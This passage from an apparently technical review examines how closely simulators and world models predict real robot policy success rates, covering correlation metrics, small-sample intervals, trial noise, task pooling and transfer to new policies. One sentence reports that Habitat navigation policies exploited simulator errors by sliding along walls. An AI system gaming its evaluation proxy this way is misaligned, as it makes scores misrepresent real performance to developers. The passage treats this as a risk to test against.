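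If a paper reports each policy's real and proxy success rates, with the number of attempts behind them, readers don't have to choose between these views. Li, Hsu and colleagues did this for SIMPLER, so readers can calculate a 12.6-point error that the headline metrics don't show.

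## How agreement depends on the policies, trials and tasks chosen

Li, Hsu and colleagues published a success rate for each policy, so anyone can recalculate the metrics with some policies left out. The next table shows the metrics for the coke can task, first with all six policies and then without the two weakest, Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin).

| Metric | All six policies | Best four |
|---|---|---|
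| Pearson correlation | 0.976 | 0.62 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MMRV | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Regret@1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 12.6 | 13.2 |

Both columns come from the same simulator, robot and trials. A developer choosing between policies that already work needs the second column, but papers usually report something closer to the first.

MMRV appears more stable than the correlations when the two weak policies are removed, but its maximum possible value also falls, from 0.720 to 0.140. The simulator's MMRV therefore rises from 4% of the maximum to a third of it. The mean absolute error hardly changes because it averages each policy's own error, which doesn't depend on the other policies in the pool. In this respect, requiring a proxy to match the real success rates has an advantage over the other criteria.

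### Range restriction

Statisticians call this fall in r range restriction. Suppose each proxy score is a straight-line function of the real success rate plus an error:

S = a + bR + e

If V is the variance of the real rates and E is the variance of the errors, then

r² = b²V / (b²V + E)

The proxy determines b and E, but V depends only on which policies the researchers tested. So with the same proxy, r approaches 1 as the policies spread out and 0 as they bunch together.

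For the coke can, b is 0.98 and the errors have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The real rates have a standard deviation of 31 points across all six policies and 6 points across the best four. With the smaller spread and the same b and E, the formula predicts an r of about 0.67 for the best four. The actual value is 0.62, so the narrower range explains most of the fall. The simulator's errors aren't much larger for good policies than for bad ones, but they are large compared with the differences between good policies.

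Adding a very weak policy instead raises r. For the top three coke-can policies alone, r is −0.93. With the barely trained RT-1 (Begin) included, r rises to +0.97, although the proxy still ranks the top three in reverse order.

A proxy that only separates policies that work from policies that don't can have as high an r as the simulator. Suppose an invented proxy gives 70% to each of the four good policies and 10% to each of the two bad ones. Its r is 0.975, the same as the simulator's when calculated from the rounded rates. Its ρ is 0.83, better than the simulator's 0.77. The simulator does better only on MMRV, at 0.031 against 0.067. An r of 0.976 on these six policies is therefore no evidence that a simulator can do more than separate the good policies from the bad ones.

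A test of a proxy should include early checkpoints if developers will use the proxy to see when a network starts to work during training, but not if they will use it to choose between two finished policies.

Researchers sometimes check a correlation by leaving out one policy at a time. On the coke can task, this check would not reveal the problem, because r stays at 0.95 or above whichever policy we remove. Either of the two weak policies is enough to keep the range of scores wide, so r falls only when we remove both.

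A proxy's scores can also fall in too narrow a range to separate the policies. *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, tested five vision-language-action policies on real robots and compared several proxies for them. For one proxy, the LIBERO simulator, the researchers trained the policies further on LIBERO data and then ran each one 4,500 times. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, although they ranged from poor to good on the real robots. With 4,500 runs, the random error in each simulated score is less than half a point, so more runs would not have helped separate the policies on a test this easy.

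### Intervals for a handful of policies

Even with a suitable range, six policies are a small sample, and another six might have given a different r. The usual way to estimate how different is the Fisher transformation, which stretches r onto a scale where its sampling error is roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(N − 3)

For r = 0.976, z is 2.205. With six policies the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.577, so the 95% interval for z is 2.205 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or 1.07 to 3.34. Converting each end back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval for r of 0.79 to 0.997.

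The next table gives the same calculation for some other published correlations.

| Comparison | Policies | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS against the RoboArena leaderboard | 4 | 0.98 | 0.33 to 0.9996 |
| SIMPLER, coke can | 6 | 0.976 | 0.79 to 0.997 |
| OSCAR against RoboArena | 7 | 0.852 | 0.28 to 0.98 |
| RoboWorld against RoboArena | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |

The first two correlations are almost equal, but the first is much weaker evidence because it comes from two fewer policies. With three policies, the formula for the confidence interval divides by zero, so there is no interval. The correlation of 0.62 for the best four coke-can policies has an interval from −0.84 to 0.99. The drop from 0.976 to 0.62 shows that the higher correlation depends on including the weak policies, but four policies are too few to show how well the simulator ranks good policies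 in general.

The calculation assumes that the policies are independent random draws from a population whose real and proxy scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Robot studies break both assumptions. Li, Hsu and colleagues chose their policies by hand, three of the six are checkpoints of the same network, and the real rates cluster near the two ends of the scale. The intervals are therefore rough, and they probably make the proxy look more reliable than it is when several policies are closely related.

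Rankings allow a simpler check that doesn't assume a normal distribution. A proxy that ordered N policies at random would get the order exactly right with probability 1/N!, where N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1.

| Policies | Chance that a random order is perfect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 |

A perfect ranking of three policies on one task is therefore weak evidence, and several of the perfect MMRV scores in the literature come from three policies. Ties in the real results can weaken the evidence further. In SIMPLER's block-stacking test, only one of the three policies ever stacked the blocks on the real robot, so any proxy that scores that policy highest gets an MMRV of 0. A random order does this one time in three. On the coke can task, a random order of the six policies would match or beat the simulator's ρ of 0.77 about one time in 20.

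### Noise from a limited number of trials

A success rate measured over n independent trials is an estimate with a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the policy's true probability of success. RT-1 (Converged) succeeded in 85.3% of its 75 real trials, with a standard error of 4.1 points, and RT-1 (15%) succeeded in 92.0%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The difference between them is 6.7 points, with a standard error of √(4.1² + 3.1²), or 5.1 points.

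RT-1 (15%) beat RT-1 (Converged) by 6.7 points in the real trials, or 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The simulator ranks the two in the opposite order, which accounts for all of the regret on this task. Either the simulator's ranking or the ranking from the 75 real trials may be wrong.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the testers would need about 350 real trials per policy. For the one-can difference between RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X, they would need about 7,000. They could reduce these numbers by comparing the policies layout by layout, because every policy faced the same 75 can positions, but that requires individual trial results, and only the rates are published.

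Noise in the real scores lowers r and ρ on average, even if the proxy is perfect. Random error moves points off the line, and policies with similar true rates change places. In one small study the noise can also raise r by luck. The average effect on r is approximately

expected r ≈ true r × √[V / (V + noise variance)]

where V is now the variance of the policies' true success rates. We can estimate V for the coke can by subtracting the noise expected in 75 trials from the variance of the published rates. The next table uses this to estimate the correlation that a proxy with exactly the right success rates would get.

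| Real trials per policy | All six policies | Best four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 75 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With all six policies, noise hardly matters because their performance differs so much. With the best four and 75 trials, even a perfect simulator would average a correlation of only about 0.84, so part of the drop to 0.62 comes from noise in the robot results rather than simulator error. Dividing 0.62 by 0.84 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.74, but this is very rough with only four policies.

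MMRV has the same problem. A perfect proxy scores 0 only if the real trials rank the policies in their true order, so noise can only raise its score.

Proxy scores contain noise too, but developers can usually reduce it easily by running more rollouts. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RoboWorld*. They built a world model for testing policies, started each rollout from the first images of a real RoboArena session, and had GPT-4o score the generated videos. Over 4,186 rollouts, about 520 for each of eight policies, they found r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970 against the leaderboard. The rollouts took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

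When the team recalculated r with different numbers of world-model rollouts, it rose as they added more. Plotting r against the number of rollouts is good practice, because a curve that levels off shows that the proxy side has enough trials. The team credits the increase to a wider variety of scenes and tasks, but each extra rollout also reduced random error, and the curve can't separate the two effects. Adding world-model rollouts also doesn't reduce noise in the leaderboard scores, which stayed the same throughout.

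Jeon and colleagues also varied how they scored the videos. Their standard method gives each video 0 to 5 points for partial progress and tells GPT-4o to use the wrist camera only to spot errors in the generated video.

| Scoring method | Judge | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial progress, 0 to 5 | GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Partial progress, 0 to 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | – |
| Success or failure only | GPT-4o | 0.901 | 0.922 |
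| Success or failure only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.876 | – |
| Partial progress, with the wrist camera also used to judge success | GPT-4o | – | 0.862 |

The world model and the policies are the same in every row, so the judge and the scoring rule alone changed r by up to 0.11. Swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking of eight lowers ρ from 1 to 0.976, so the differences in the last column amount to a few such swaps. These comparisons used the same eight policies as the headline result. If the team chose its scoring method after seeing these results, the 0.989 is probably a little too high for new policies.

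### Pooling tasks of different difficulty

A robotics team with few policies often has several tasks, so it can add points to its plot by plotting each combination of policy and task separately. This can produce a high r even when the proxy is useless for comparing policies. The following example uses three invented policies and two tasks.

| | Easy task, real | Easy task, proxy | Hard task, real | Hard task, proxy |
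|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Policy 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The proxy ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order on both tasks, so r is −1 within each task, and a developer who trusted it would choose the worst policy both times. But across all six points r is 0.97, because the proxy correctly scores the easy task higher than the hard one. Spearman's ρ is lower, at 0.54. This is the reverse of range restriction, because the difference between the tasks widens the range of scores, as including a barely trained checkpoint does.

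Xiao and colleagues pooled their results in this way in H2RBench. For each combination of four training methods and four tasks, they trained one policy for the simulator and another for the real robot, and compared the two success rates. They calculated r and ρ over all 16 combinations because a correlation over the four methods in a single task would be unstable.

The pooled figures mix how well a proxy separates good policies from bad ones with how well it separates easy tasks from hard ones. In the simulator, the four methods averaged 65% on putting a mug on a plate and 56% on stacking bowls, but only 13% on fitting a ring over a peg and 13% on putting three toys in a box. Differences between tasks account for about 73% of the variation in the 16 simulated success rates. If they account for a similar share of the variation in the real rates, a proxy that gave all four methods the real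 average success rate for each task would have an r of about √0.73, or 0.85, compared with the published 0.894.

Xiao and colleagues calculated r and ρ across all 16 combinations, but they calculated MMRV within each task and averaged the four results. The problem of comparing a mug with a peg therefore affects r and ρ but not the MMRV of 0.06, although the abstract lists the three together as if MMRV also covered all 16 combinations. The per-task MMRVs are also much more informative than their average.

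| Task | MMRV |
|---|---|
| Mug on plate | 0.000 |
| Stacking bowls | 0.171 |
| Ring over peg | 0.037 |
| Toys in box | 0.033 |

Most of the disagreement comes from stacking, and much of it from one method, AMPLIFY, which predicts how points in the image will move. Xiao and colleagues think the jerkier motion of real demonstrations hurts AMPLIFY. A person recorded those demonstrations by guiding the robot, while motion-planning software generated the simulated ones. Without AMPLIFY, the average MMRV falls from 0.060 to 0.007, but the pooled r rises only from 0.894 to 0.924. It is therefore hard to tell from r alone that one of the four methods behaves differently in simulation.

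A better way to combine several tasks is to subtract each task's average from the real and proxy scores before pooling them, which removes differences in difficulty. In the invented example, this changes the correlation from 0.97 to −1. Another way is to calculate the metric within each task and average the results, as Jain and colleagues did.

In one study, researchers reconstructed six real scenes in simulation from video scans, then ran each of five policies 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in each simulated one. The average r between simulated and real results was 0.83, and the lowest r in a single scene, before any allowance for noise, was 0.81. The r between the policies' overall scores in simulation and on RoboArena was 0.98.

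The 0.83 measures how well a simulation of a particular scene predicts how policies rank in that scene, with 20 noisy real trials for each policy. The 0.98 compares averages over many trials, which are steadier, and it covers only four policies because nobody had tested the fifth on RoboArena. Jain and colleagues also point out that RoboArena includes soft objects and complicated contact that the simulations leave out. The higher figure is therefore more useful for judging which policy is generally stronger than for predicting how policies will rank in a particular kitchen.

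The correlation between overall scores can be high even when the two sets of tests have little in common. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn RoboArena's starting images into mine tunnels, spacecraft interiors and disaster sites, then ran the eight policies there in their world model. The correlation with the ordinary leaderboard was still 0.970. They suggest that the method could be used to check policies before sending them to such places. But they didn't test real robots there, so the result shows only that policies which do well in ordinary rooms also scored well in the generated scenes. The correlation would probably have been similar if the world model were badly wrong about mines in a way that affected every policy equally.

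### Resampling trials, tasks and policies

A bootstrap can also produce an interval, by treating the collected data as a stand-in for the population. The researcher randomly draws a new sample from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric, hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval accounts for variation in whatever the researcher resamples, such as policies, trials or tasks.

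Jain and colleagues sampled 50 real and 50 simulated rollouts, averaged them for each policy, calculated r and MMRV, and repeated this 500 times. Their intervals therefore reflect noise from the number of trials. If they drew the 50 from a single scene, where each policy had only 20 real rollouts, the resampled averages would vary about a third less than they should (√(20/50) = 0.63) and the intervals would be too narrow. Every draw used the same five policies, so the intervals don't measure how much r would change with a different five.

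A video world model usually predicts a compressed code for each image and then decodes it. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) trained the compression so that the next code was easier to predict from the current one, and tested whether this made a world model a better evaluator. Three policies attempted 17 tasks in each of five world models, and a vision-language model judged the videos. Scardecchia and Yang then computed r between the simulated and real success rates across policies and tasks. They ran the test with two different numbers of denoising steps, because these models produce an image by removing noise in steps and fewer steps take less computation. The ± figures are standard errors from a bootstrap that resampled tasks.

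| World model | r with 10 steps | r with 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard compression | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.07 |
| Original compression network, no further training | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| New decoder only | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.15 ± 0.07 |
| New decoder, trained to recover the robot's action | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
| New decoder, trained to predict the next code | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |

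With two steps, the best new model leads the standard one by 0.46, more than four times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two estimates are independent. This is strong evidence that the training helps when computing is limited. With ten steps, the lead is 0.11, less than one standard error, and the original network, without further training, did as well as one of the two new models. Scardecchia and Yang conclude that the new models agree better with the real world in both settings, but the ten-step results are too close to support this.

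The two estimates aren't independent, because all five world models were tested on the same tasks and policies. A set of tasks that suits one model will often suit another. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing one set of tasks, calculating r for both models on it, and recording the difference. The interval for that difference is usually narrower than the separate standard errors suggest, so it is the right test for a claim that one proxy is better than another.

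The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs and variation from the choice of policies. Scardecchia and Yang trained each world model once for this test, and a second run might have scored differently. They used only three policies, so the 51 combinations of policy and task give much more information about which tasks are hard than about which policies are better.

Resampling the policies instead would show how much the result depends on them, but it works badly with so few. If we drew samples of six policies at random from the coke-can six, allowing repeats, about 9% of the samples would contain neither weak policy. Those samples would have the lowest correlations and would set the lower end of a 95% interval. This would repeat the finding in the first table in this section's calculations that r is high as long as at least one weak policy is present.

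### What to report with an agreement figure

A study should report how many policies it tested and how closely they are related, since several checkpoints of one network provide less evidence than the same number of separate designs. The range of real success rates matters as much as the number of policies. If one policy almost always fails, the study should also report the metrics without it.

The number of real and proxy trials per policy helps readers judge whether the differences between neighbouring policies are larger than the noise. If there are several tasks, researchers should state whether they calculated each metric within tasks or across them, and give the within-task values if they pooled. They should also say whether an interval accounts for variation in trials, tasks or policies.

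SIMPLER's coke-can test used a single task to compare six policies, including three checkpoints of RT-1, with real success rates from 13% to 92%. Each policy had 75 real trials and at least 300 simulated ones. The correlation was 0.976, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.997 for the choice of policies. Among the four policies that succeeded more than 75% of the time, the correlation was 0.62, but four policies are too few for a useful interval.

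## Whether agreement carries over to new policies, conditions and kinds of failure

Researchers validate a proxy on policies they have already run on a robot, but developers then use it to judge policies that nobody has run. The published agreement helps those developers only if it also roughly holds for the new policies. Researchers disagree about how often it does, and most validation studies include too few policies to settle the question.

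### New policies in SIMPLER

Zhou and colleagues ran SIMPLER on six policies, of which only Octo was in SIMPLER's original tests. The others included the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, MiniVLA and Open-π0, an open-source reproduction of π0. Each policy attempted each of four tasks 50 times on a real WidowX arm and 50 times in simulation. Only one task, moving a toy eggplant into a basket, came with SIMPLER. The team added the task of moving the eggplant into a sink and built the simulated drawer by following the SIMPLER guide.

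The next table gives the agreement over all six policies, calculated from the published counts, and the success rates of Open-π0.

| Task | r | MMRV | Open-π0, real | Open-π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 0.94 | 0.15 | 48% | 68% |
| Close drawer | 0.27 | 0.46 | 90% | 48% |
| Eggplant to basket | 0.13 | 0.22 | 14% | 90% |
| Eggplant to sink | 0.85 | 0.00 | 94% | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues point to the sink task, where Open-π0 almost always succeeds on the robot and almost always fails in simulation. They conclude that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, so SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy. It seems to depend on the task too, because in the table SIMPLER underrates Open-π0 by 82 percentage points on the sink task and overrates it by 76 on the basket task. These two errors largely cancel, so the policy's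 average success rates over the four tasks look close, at 62% on the robot and 55% in simulation.

A developer could not have spotted the problem with the sink task from r or MMRV. Open-π0 scored highest in both simulation and the real trials, and the other five policies failed all 50 real attempts, so MMRV is 0.

A simulator that ranks existing policies well can still rank a new one wrongly. On the basket task without Open-π0, SIMPLER's MMRV is 0.012 and it correctly ranks MiniVLA first. Li, Hsu and colleagues had found an MMRV of 0 on their version of the task with three policies. Either result would have given a developer good reason to trust the simulator. But Open-π0 succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 14% on the robot, while MiniVLA succeeds 20% of the time in simulation and 76% on the robot. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore choose Open-π0, and regret@1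 would rise from 0 to 62 points.

Zhou and colleagues compared SIMPLER with their own automated test station, AutoEval, and with action error, whose sign was flipped as in the original SIMPLER study. The figures are averages over the four tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Method | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEval | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| SIMPLER | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Action error (five policies) | −0.71 | 0.63 |

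The action-error row leaves out MiniVLA, whose error is missing from the paper. Normalising the errors first would change the row's r to −0.36, which still has the wrong sign. AutoEval does best because it uses the real robot, so only its automatic judge and its resetting of the scene can go wrong. The published averages for AutoEval, 0.942 and 0.015, include a fifth task, folding a cloth. On that task, AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 attempts by Open-π0, while people counted 3 in a separate 50.

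### Three simulators and four kinds of change

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, from June 2026, compares three simulators on the same five vision-language-action models. Three belong to the π family (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) and two are versions of NVIDIA's GR00T (N1.6 and N1.7). The team matched nine tabletop tasks between simulation and a real arm, then made four kinds of change to them:

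- the appearance of the scene, such as lighting or blur
- the layout of the objects
- the wording of the instruction
- the objects themselves, which the policies had not seen before.

The study covers 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. SIMPLER has no test with new objects, and the team ran it on only seven of the nine tasks. The table gives Spearman's ρ for each kind of change, followed by the averages.

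| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

VLA-Arena ranks the policies perfectly when the wording changes but no better than chance when the appearance changes. SIMPLER does best on changes in appearance and worst on changes in wording. Validating either simulator on the kind of change it handles best would therefore have given a developer far too much confidence in its results on the kind it handles worst.

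REALM has the best averages, but it would not have led to better choices than VLA-Arena, because both ranked π0.5 first under every kind of change. π0.5 did best on the real robot under three of the four kinds, but GR00T N1.7 did best when the appearance changed.

The real results are also noisy. For each kind of change, each policy made only five real attempts per task, or about 45 over the nine tasks. At success rates near 50%, a gap of less than about 20 points between two policies could easily be due to chance. The authors rightly say that their results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

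The team also measured whether the same changes hurt a policy most in simulation and in reality. For each policy, the sensitivity to one kind of change is

sensitivity = (highest success rate − success rate under this change) / (highest − lowest)

where the highest and lowest are taken over the kinds of change. The least harmful change therefore scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. These are the averages over the five policies.

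| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Wording | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| New objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | – |

On the real robot, every policy's performance fell most with new objects. The same was true in REALM, but in VLA-Arena performance always fell most with a new layout. A developer relying on VLA-Arena might therefore collect more demonstrations with objects in different places when the policy needed demonstrations with more kinds of object.

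The sensitivity score shows which change lowers success most, but not by how much. A policy that succeeds 80%, 78%, 74% and 70% of the time under the four changes gets scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A policy that succeeds 80%, 68%, 44% and 20% of the time gets the same scores, although it is far less reliable with new objects.

The study reports that simulators with better rankings also had more realistic sensitivities, which is plausible but based on three simulators. The team had also improved REALM's layout test, which originally moved the background objects but not the target.

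### Light training in the simulator

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the simulator looks unfamiliar. The team therefore gave the five policies a little extra training on demonstrations recorded in REALM. The average ρ rose from 0.700 to 0.875, MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivity scores fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Some policies became worse at some tasks, such as stacking cubes, even though overall agreement improved.

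Training on ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the rankings were still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no extra training. The paper suggests that the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as a reworded instruction.

The team identified this amount as the best using the same policies and real results that it used to measure agreement, so the gain could be smaller for a sixth policy, particularly one that learns faster or slower from ten demonstrations.

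PolaRiS had an average r of 0.83 in the tests by Jain and colleagues, but only about 0.32 on the tasks and policies of Ranawaka and colleagues, who skipped the recommended extra training. Skipping it may have caused some of the drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that PolaRiS fails on new tasks.

### Agreement on how policies fail

A proxy can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about why the worse ones fail, which matters to a developer who watches the rollouts to decide what to fix. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven world models. Its main reference was the RoboTwin physics simulator, so most of its results don't measure agreement with a real robot.

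Five policies made 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin and in each world model, where they reacted to the generated images. Experts labelled each failure as a planning or execution failure and recorded the stage of the task at which it happened. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object, skips a step or does the steps in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right thing but misses the grasp or drops the object.

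For each task, Zhang and colleagues correlated the five policies' rates in the world model with their rates in RoboTwin, then averaged the correlations over tasks. They also ran RoboTwin a second time and compared the two runs, which shows roughly how well a perfect world model would score.

| Evaluator | Success rate | Planning failures | Execution failures | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
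| RoboTwin, second run | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.456 | 0.348 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.142 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.353 | −0.086 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | −0.121 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos | −0.083 | 0.008 | 0.038 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 0.102 | −0.306 | −0.123 |

DW05 agrees best on success rates and less well on planning and execution failures. Some of that drop is noise, because the second run of RoboTwin also agrees less well on failures. DW05's correlation is 63% of the second run's on success rates, 57% on planning failures and 42% on execution failures. Relative to the second run, then, DW05 compares planning failures about as well as success rates, but is clearly worse on execution failures. It does little better than chance on the stage of failure.

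A2World's correlation is positive for planning failures and negative for execution failures, and BWM's signs are reversed. The signs alone are weak evidence, because a world model with no real relationship to RoboTwin would still typically have an average correlation about 0.11 away from zero over 20 tasks with five policies. A2World probably tracks planning failures to some extent, but there is no good evidence that it tracks execution failures in either direction, or that BWM tracks either kind.

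A published correlation also may not carry over to another study. Ctrl-World's correlation on success rates was 0.173 in Zhang and colleagues' study, but its correlation with RoboTwin was 0.860 in the DreamTrue study. The DreamTrue study pooled success rates from different tasks and replayed recorded actions, while Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task and let the policies react to the generated images. The policies and most of the tasks also differed, so one can't tell how much each difference contributed.

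The rate of each kind of failure in the world models also differed from the rate in RoboTwin by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with 6 points between the two runs of RoboTwin. In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer using DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping.

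### Small changes that cause failure

Zhang and colleagues then looked for small scene changes that make a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps and picked 60 pairs of neighbouring settings between which the success rate in RoboTwin changed by at least 30 points. They measured both settings in each pair again with new random seeds, so that a lucky first result would not count, and ran the same policies in the world models.

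In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model underestimated the change in success rate. In one case, a policy's real success rate at handling a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was turned a further 20 degrees, but four of the seven world models showed an improvement, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points. DW05 was the best at comparing overall success rates but the worst at identifying which object size was harder.

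This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know where a policy stops being reliable. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so the errors would be smaller over ordinary changes, but an average over ordinary starting positions would mostly miss these sudden failures.

The same study also ran a small test on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, using four versions of a policy for each task. A2World's correlation with the real failure types was 0.51 for sweeping up rubbish and −0.21 for putting clothes in a basket. Four policies are too few for either number to mean much alone, but the best of the six world models on the first task was the worst on the second.

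### The case for relying on past agreement

Developers mostly compare similar policies, such as two checkpoints of one network or one design trained on different amounts of data. A simulator's errors are likely to affect similar policies in similar ways, so past agreement with real results may be a good guide for these comparisons even if that agreement doesn't hold for a new design.

The June 2026 study can be used to check this because its five policies come from two families. The next table counts the pairs of policies that each simulator ranked in the wrong order, using the published rankings for all the kinds of change.

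| Simulator | Wrong pairs within a family | Wrong pairs across families |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 1 of 16 | 9 of 24 |
| SIMPLER | 0 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
| REALM | 3 of 16 | 6 of 24 |
| Total | 4 of 44 (9%) | 25 of 66 (38%) |

The simulators were about four times as likely to misorder two policies from different families as two from the same family. Cowling found the same pattern with action error. The within-family comparisons may have been easy, though. On the real robot, π0.5 always beat π0 and N1.7 always beat N1.6, so a developer could have guessed the order from the version numbers.

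Agreement can carry over to a different design. In the coke-can test, four of the six policies share the RT-1 design. A straight line fitted to those four predicts real success rates of 90.4% for RT-2-X and 31.0% for Octo-Base, and the measured rates were 90.7% and 29.3%. But the same simulator was off by around 80 points for Open-π0 on the eggplant tasks, so good agreement on one task doesn't guarantee that the simulator can reliably compare new designs on another.

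*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) argues that a policy with a large lead in its world model will probably also lead in reality, even though policies scored slightly higher in the model than on the robot. This would let developers choose promising candidates without testing them all on the robot. The 20 starting positions per task came from the world model's own training distribution, so the results support the claim only for familiar scenes.

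Tests on RoboArena offer broader support because the policies vary in design. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies. But its world model replays recordings of the actions each policy took, and no recording exists for a policy that has never run on the robot. Jeon and colleagues found an r of 0.989 for eight policies. Their result is more relevant to new policies because the policies they tested chose each action in response to the generated images.

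### Testing on held-out policies and conditions

Researchers could test transfer directly by using one group of policies to choose every setting of the proxy, including its scoring rule and any extra training, and then measuring agreement on other policies with those settings unchanged. They should hold out whole families of policies, because if three checkpoints of a network helped to set up the simulator, testing a fourth tells them little about how accurately the simulator will score a different design. They should also publish the error for each held-out policy, because a correlation or an average can hide a large error on one policy.

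Holding out the strongest policies would be another useful test, because developers usually hope that a new policy will be better than the old ones. In results from Davies and colleagues, the rival video generator differed from the reference simulator by an average of about 5 points on the five weaker policies and 14 points on the three strongest. A validation study with only the weaker policies would have missed the larger error.

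A simulator validated on new layouts should also be checked against real results under new lighting or with new objects before anyone relies on it for those conditions. Some test settings should be close to the point where the policy starts to fail. Repeatedly keeping the policy with the best proxy score also favours policies that exploit the proxy's errors, as Habitat's navigation models did by sliding along walls, so researchers need to repeat these checks during development.

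A test on a few held-out families can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A proxy that is wrong on 45% of all families would still be right on all five families in a test about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 20 families in the test, a proxy that is wrong on 14% would pass about as often. Both figures assume that future policies will resemble the tested ones, which may not hold for policies built in a new way.

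## Correcting a biased proxy with a few real trials

SIMPLER underestimated the success rates of five of the six coke-can policies by at least 10 percentage points. If a proxy's errors are that regular, a developer might be able to correct for them using older policies with known real results or a few real trials of the new policy.

### A line fitted to past policies

The line fitted earlier to the coke-can success rates (real = 0.14 + 0.97 × simulated) gives a predicted real rate of 64% for a new policy that succeeded 52% of the time in simulation, the average for the six policies.

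The uncertainty in that prediction comes from how far the six known policies lie from the line. In the order of the earlier tables, their real rates differ from the line by +9.0, +0.2, −12.0, +7.0, −1.1 and −3.1 points. The squares of these errors add up to about 285. Fitting a line uses up two of the six data points, so we divide by 4 to get 71, and the square root gives a typical error s of 8.4 points. The 95% prediction interval for a new policy with simulated rate S is

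predicted rate ± t × s × √[1 + 1/N + (S − S̄)² / Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Here t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because six policies give only a rough estimate of s. For a policy near the average, the last term is close to zero, so the interval is ± 2.78 × 8.4 × √(1 + 1/6), or about ±25 points. The real rate could be anywhere from 39% to 90%, even though r is 0.976. A developer could get an interval about as narrow by running the new policy 14 times on the real robot, without using the simulator.

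If the scatter around the line stayed the same, even an unlimited number of past policies would narrow the interval only to about ±17 points, roughly what 32 real trials would give.

The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere on the line, and that the new policy comes from the same population as the old ones. The first assumption fails near the top of the scale, where the formula gives a range of 65% to 118% for a policy with a simulated rate of 80%. The second assumption is riskier, because no line fitted to the other policies would have predicted that SIMPLER would overestimate Open-π0's success rate by 76 points on the eggplant-to-basket task.

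A fitted line also can't remove errors that vary from one policy to the next. DreamTrue's fitted line is almost the diagonal, so correcting with it would have left nearly all of the 7-point average error.

### Correcting with matched scenes

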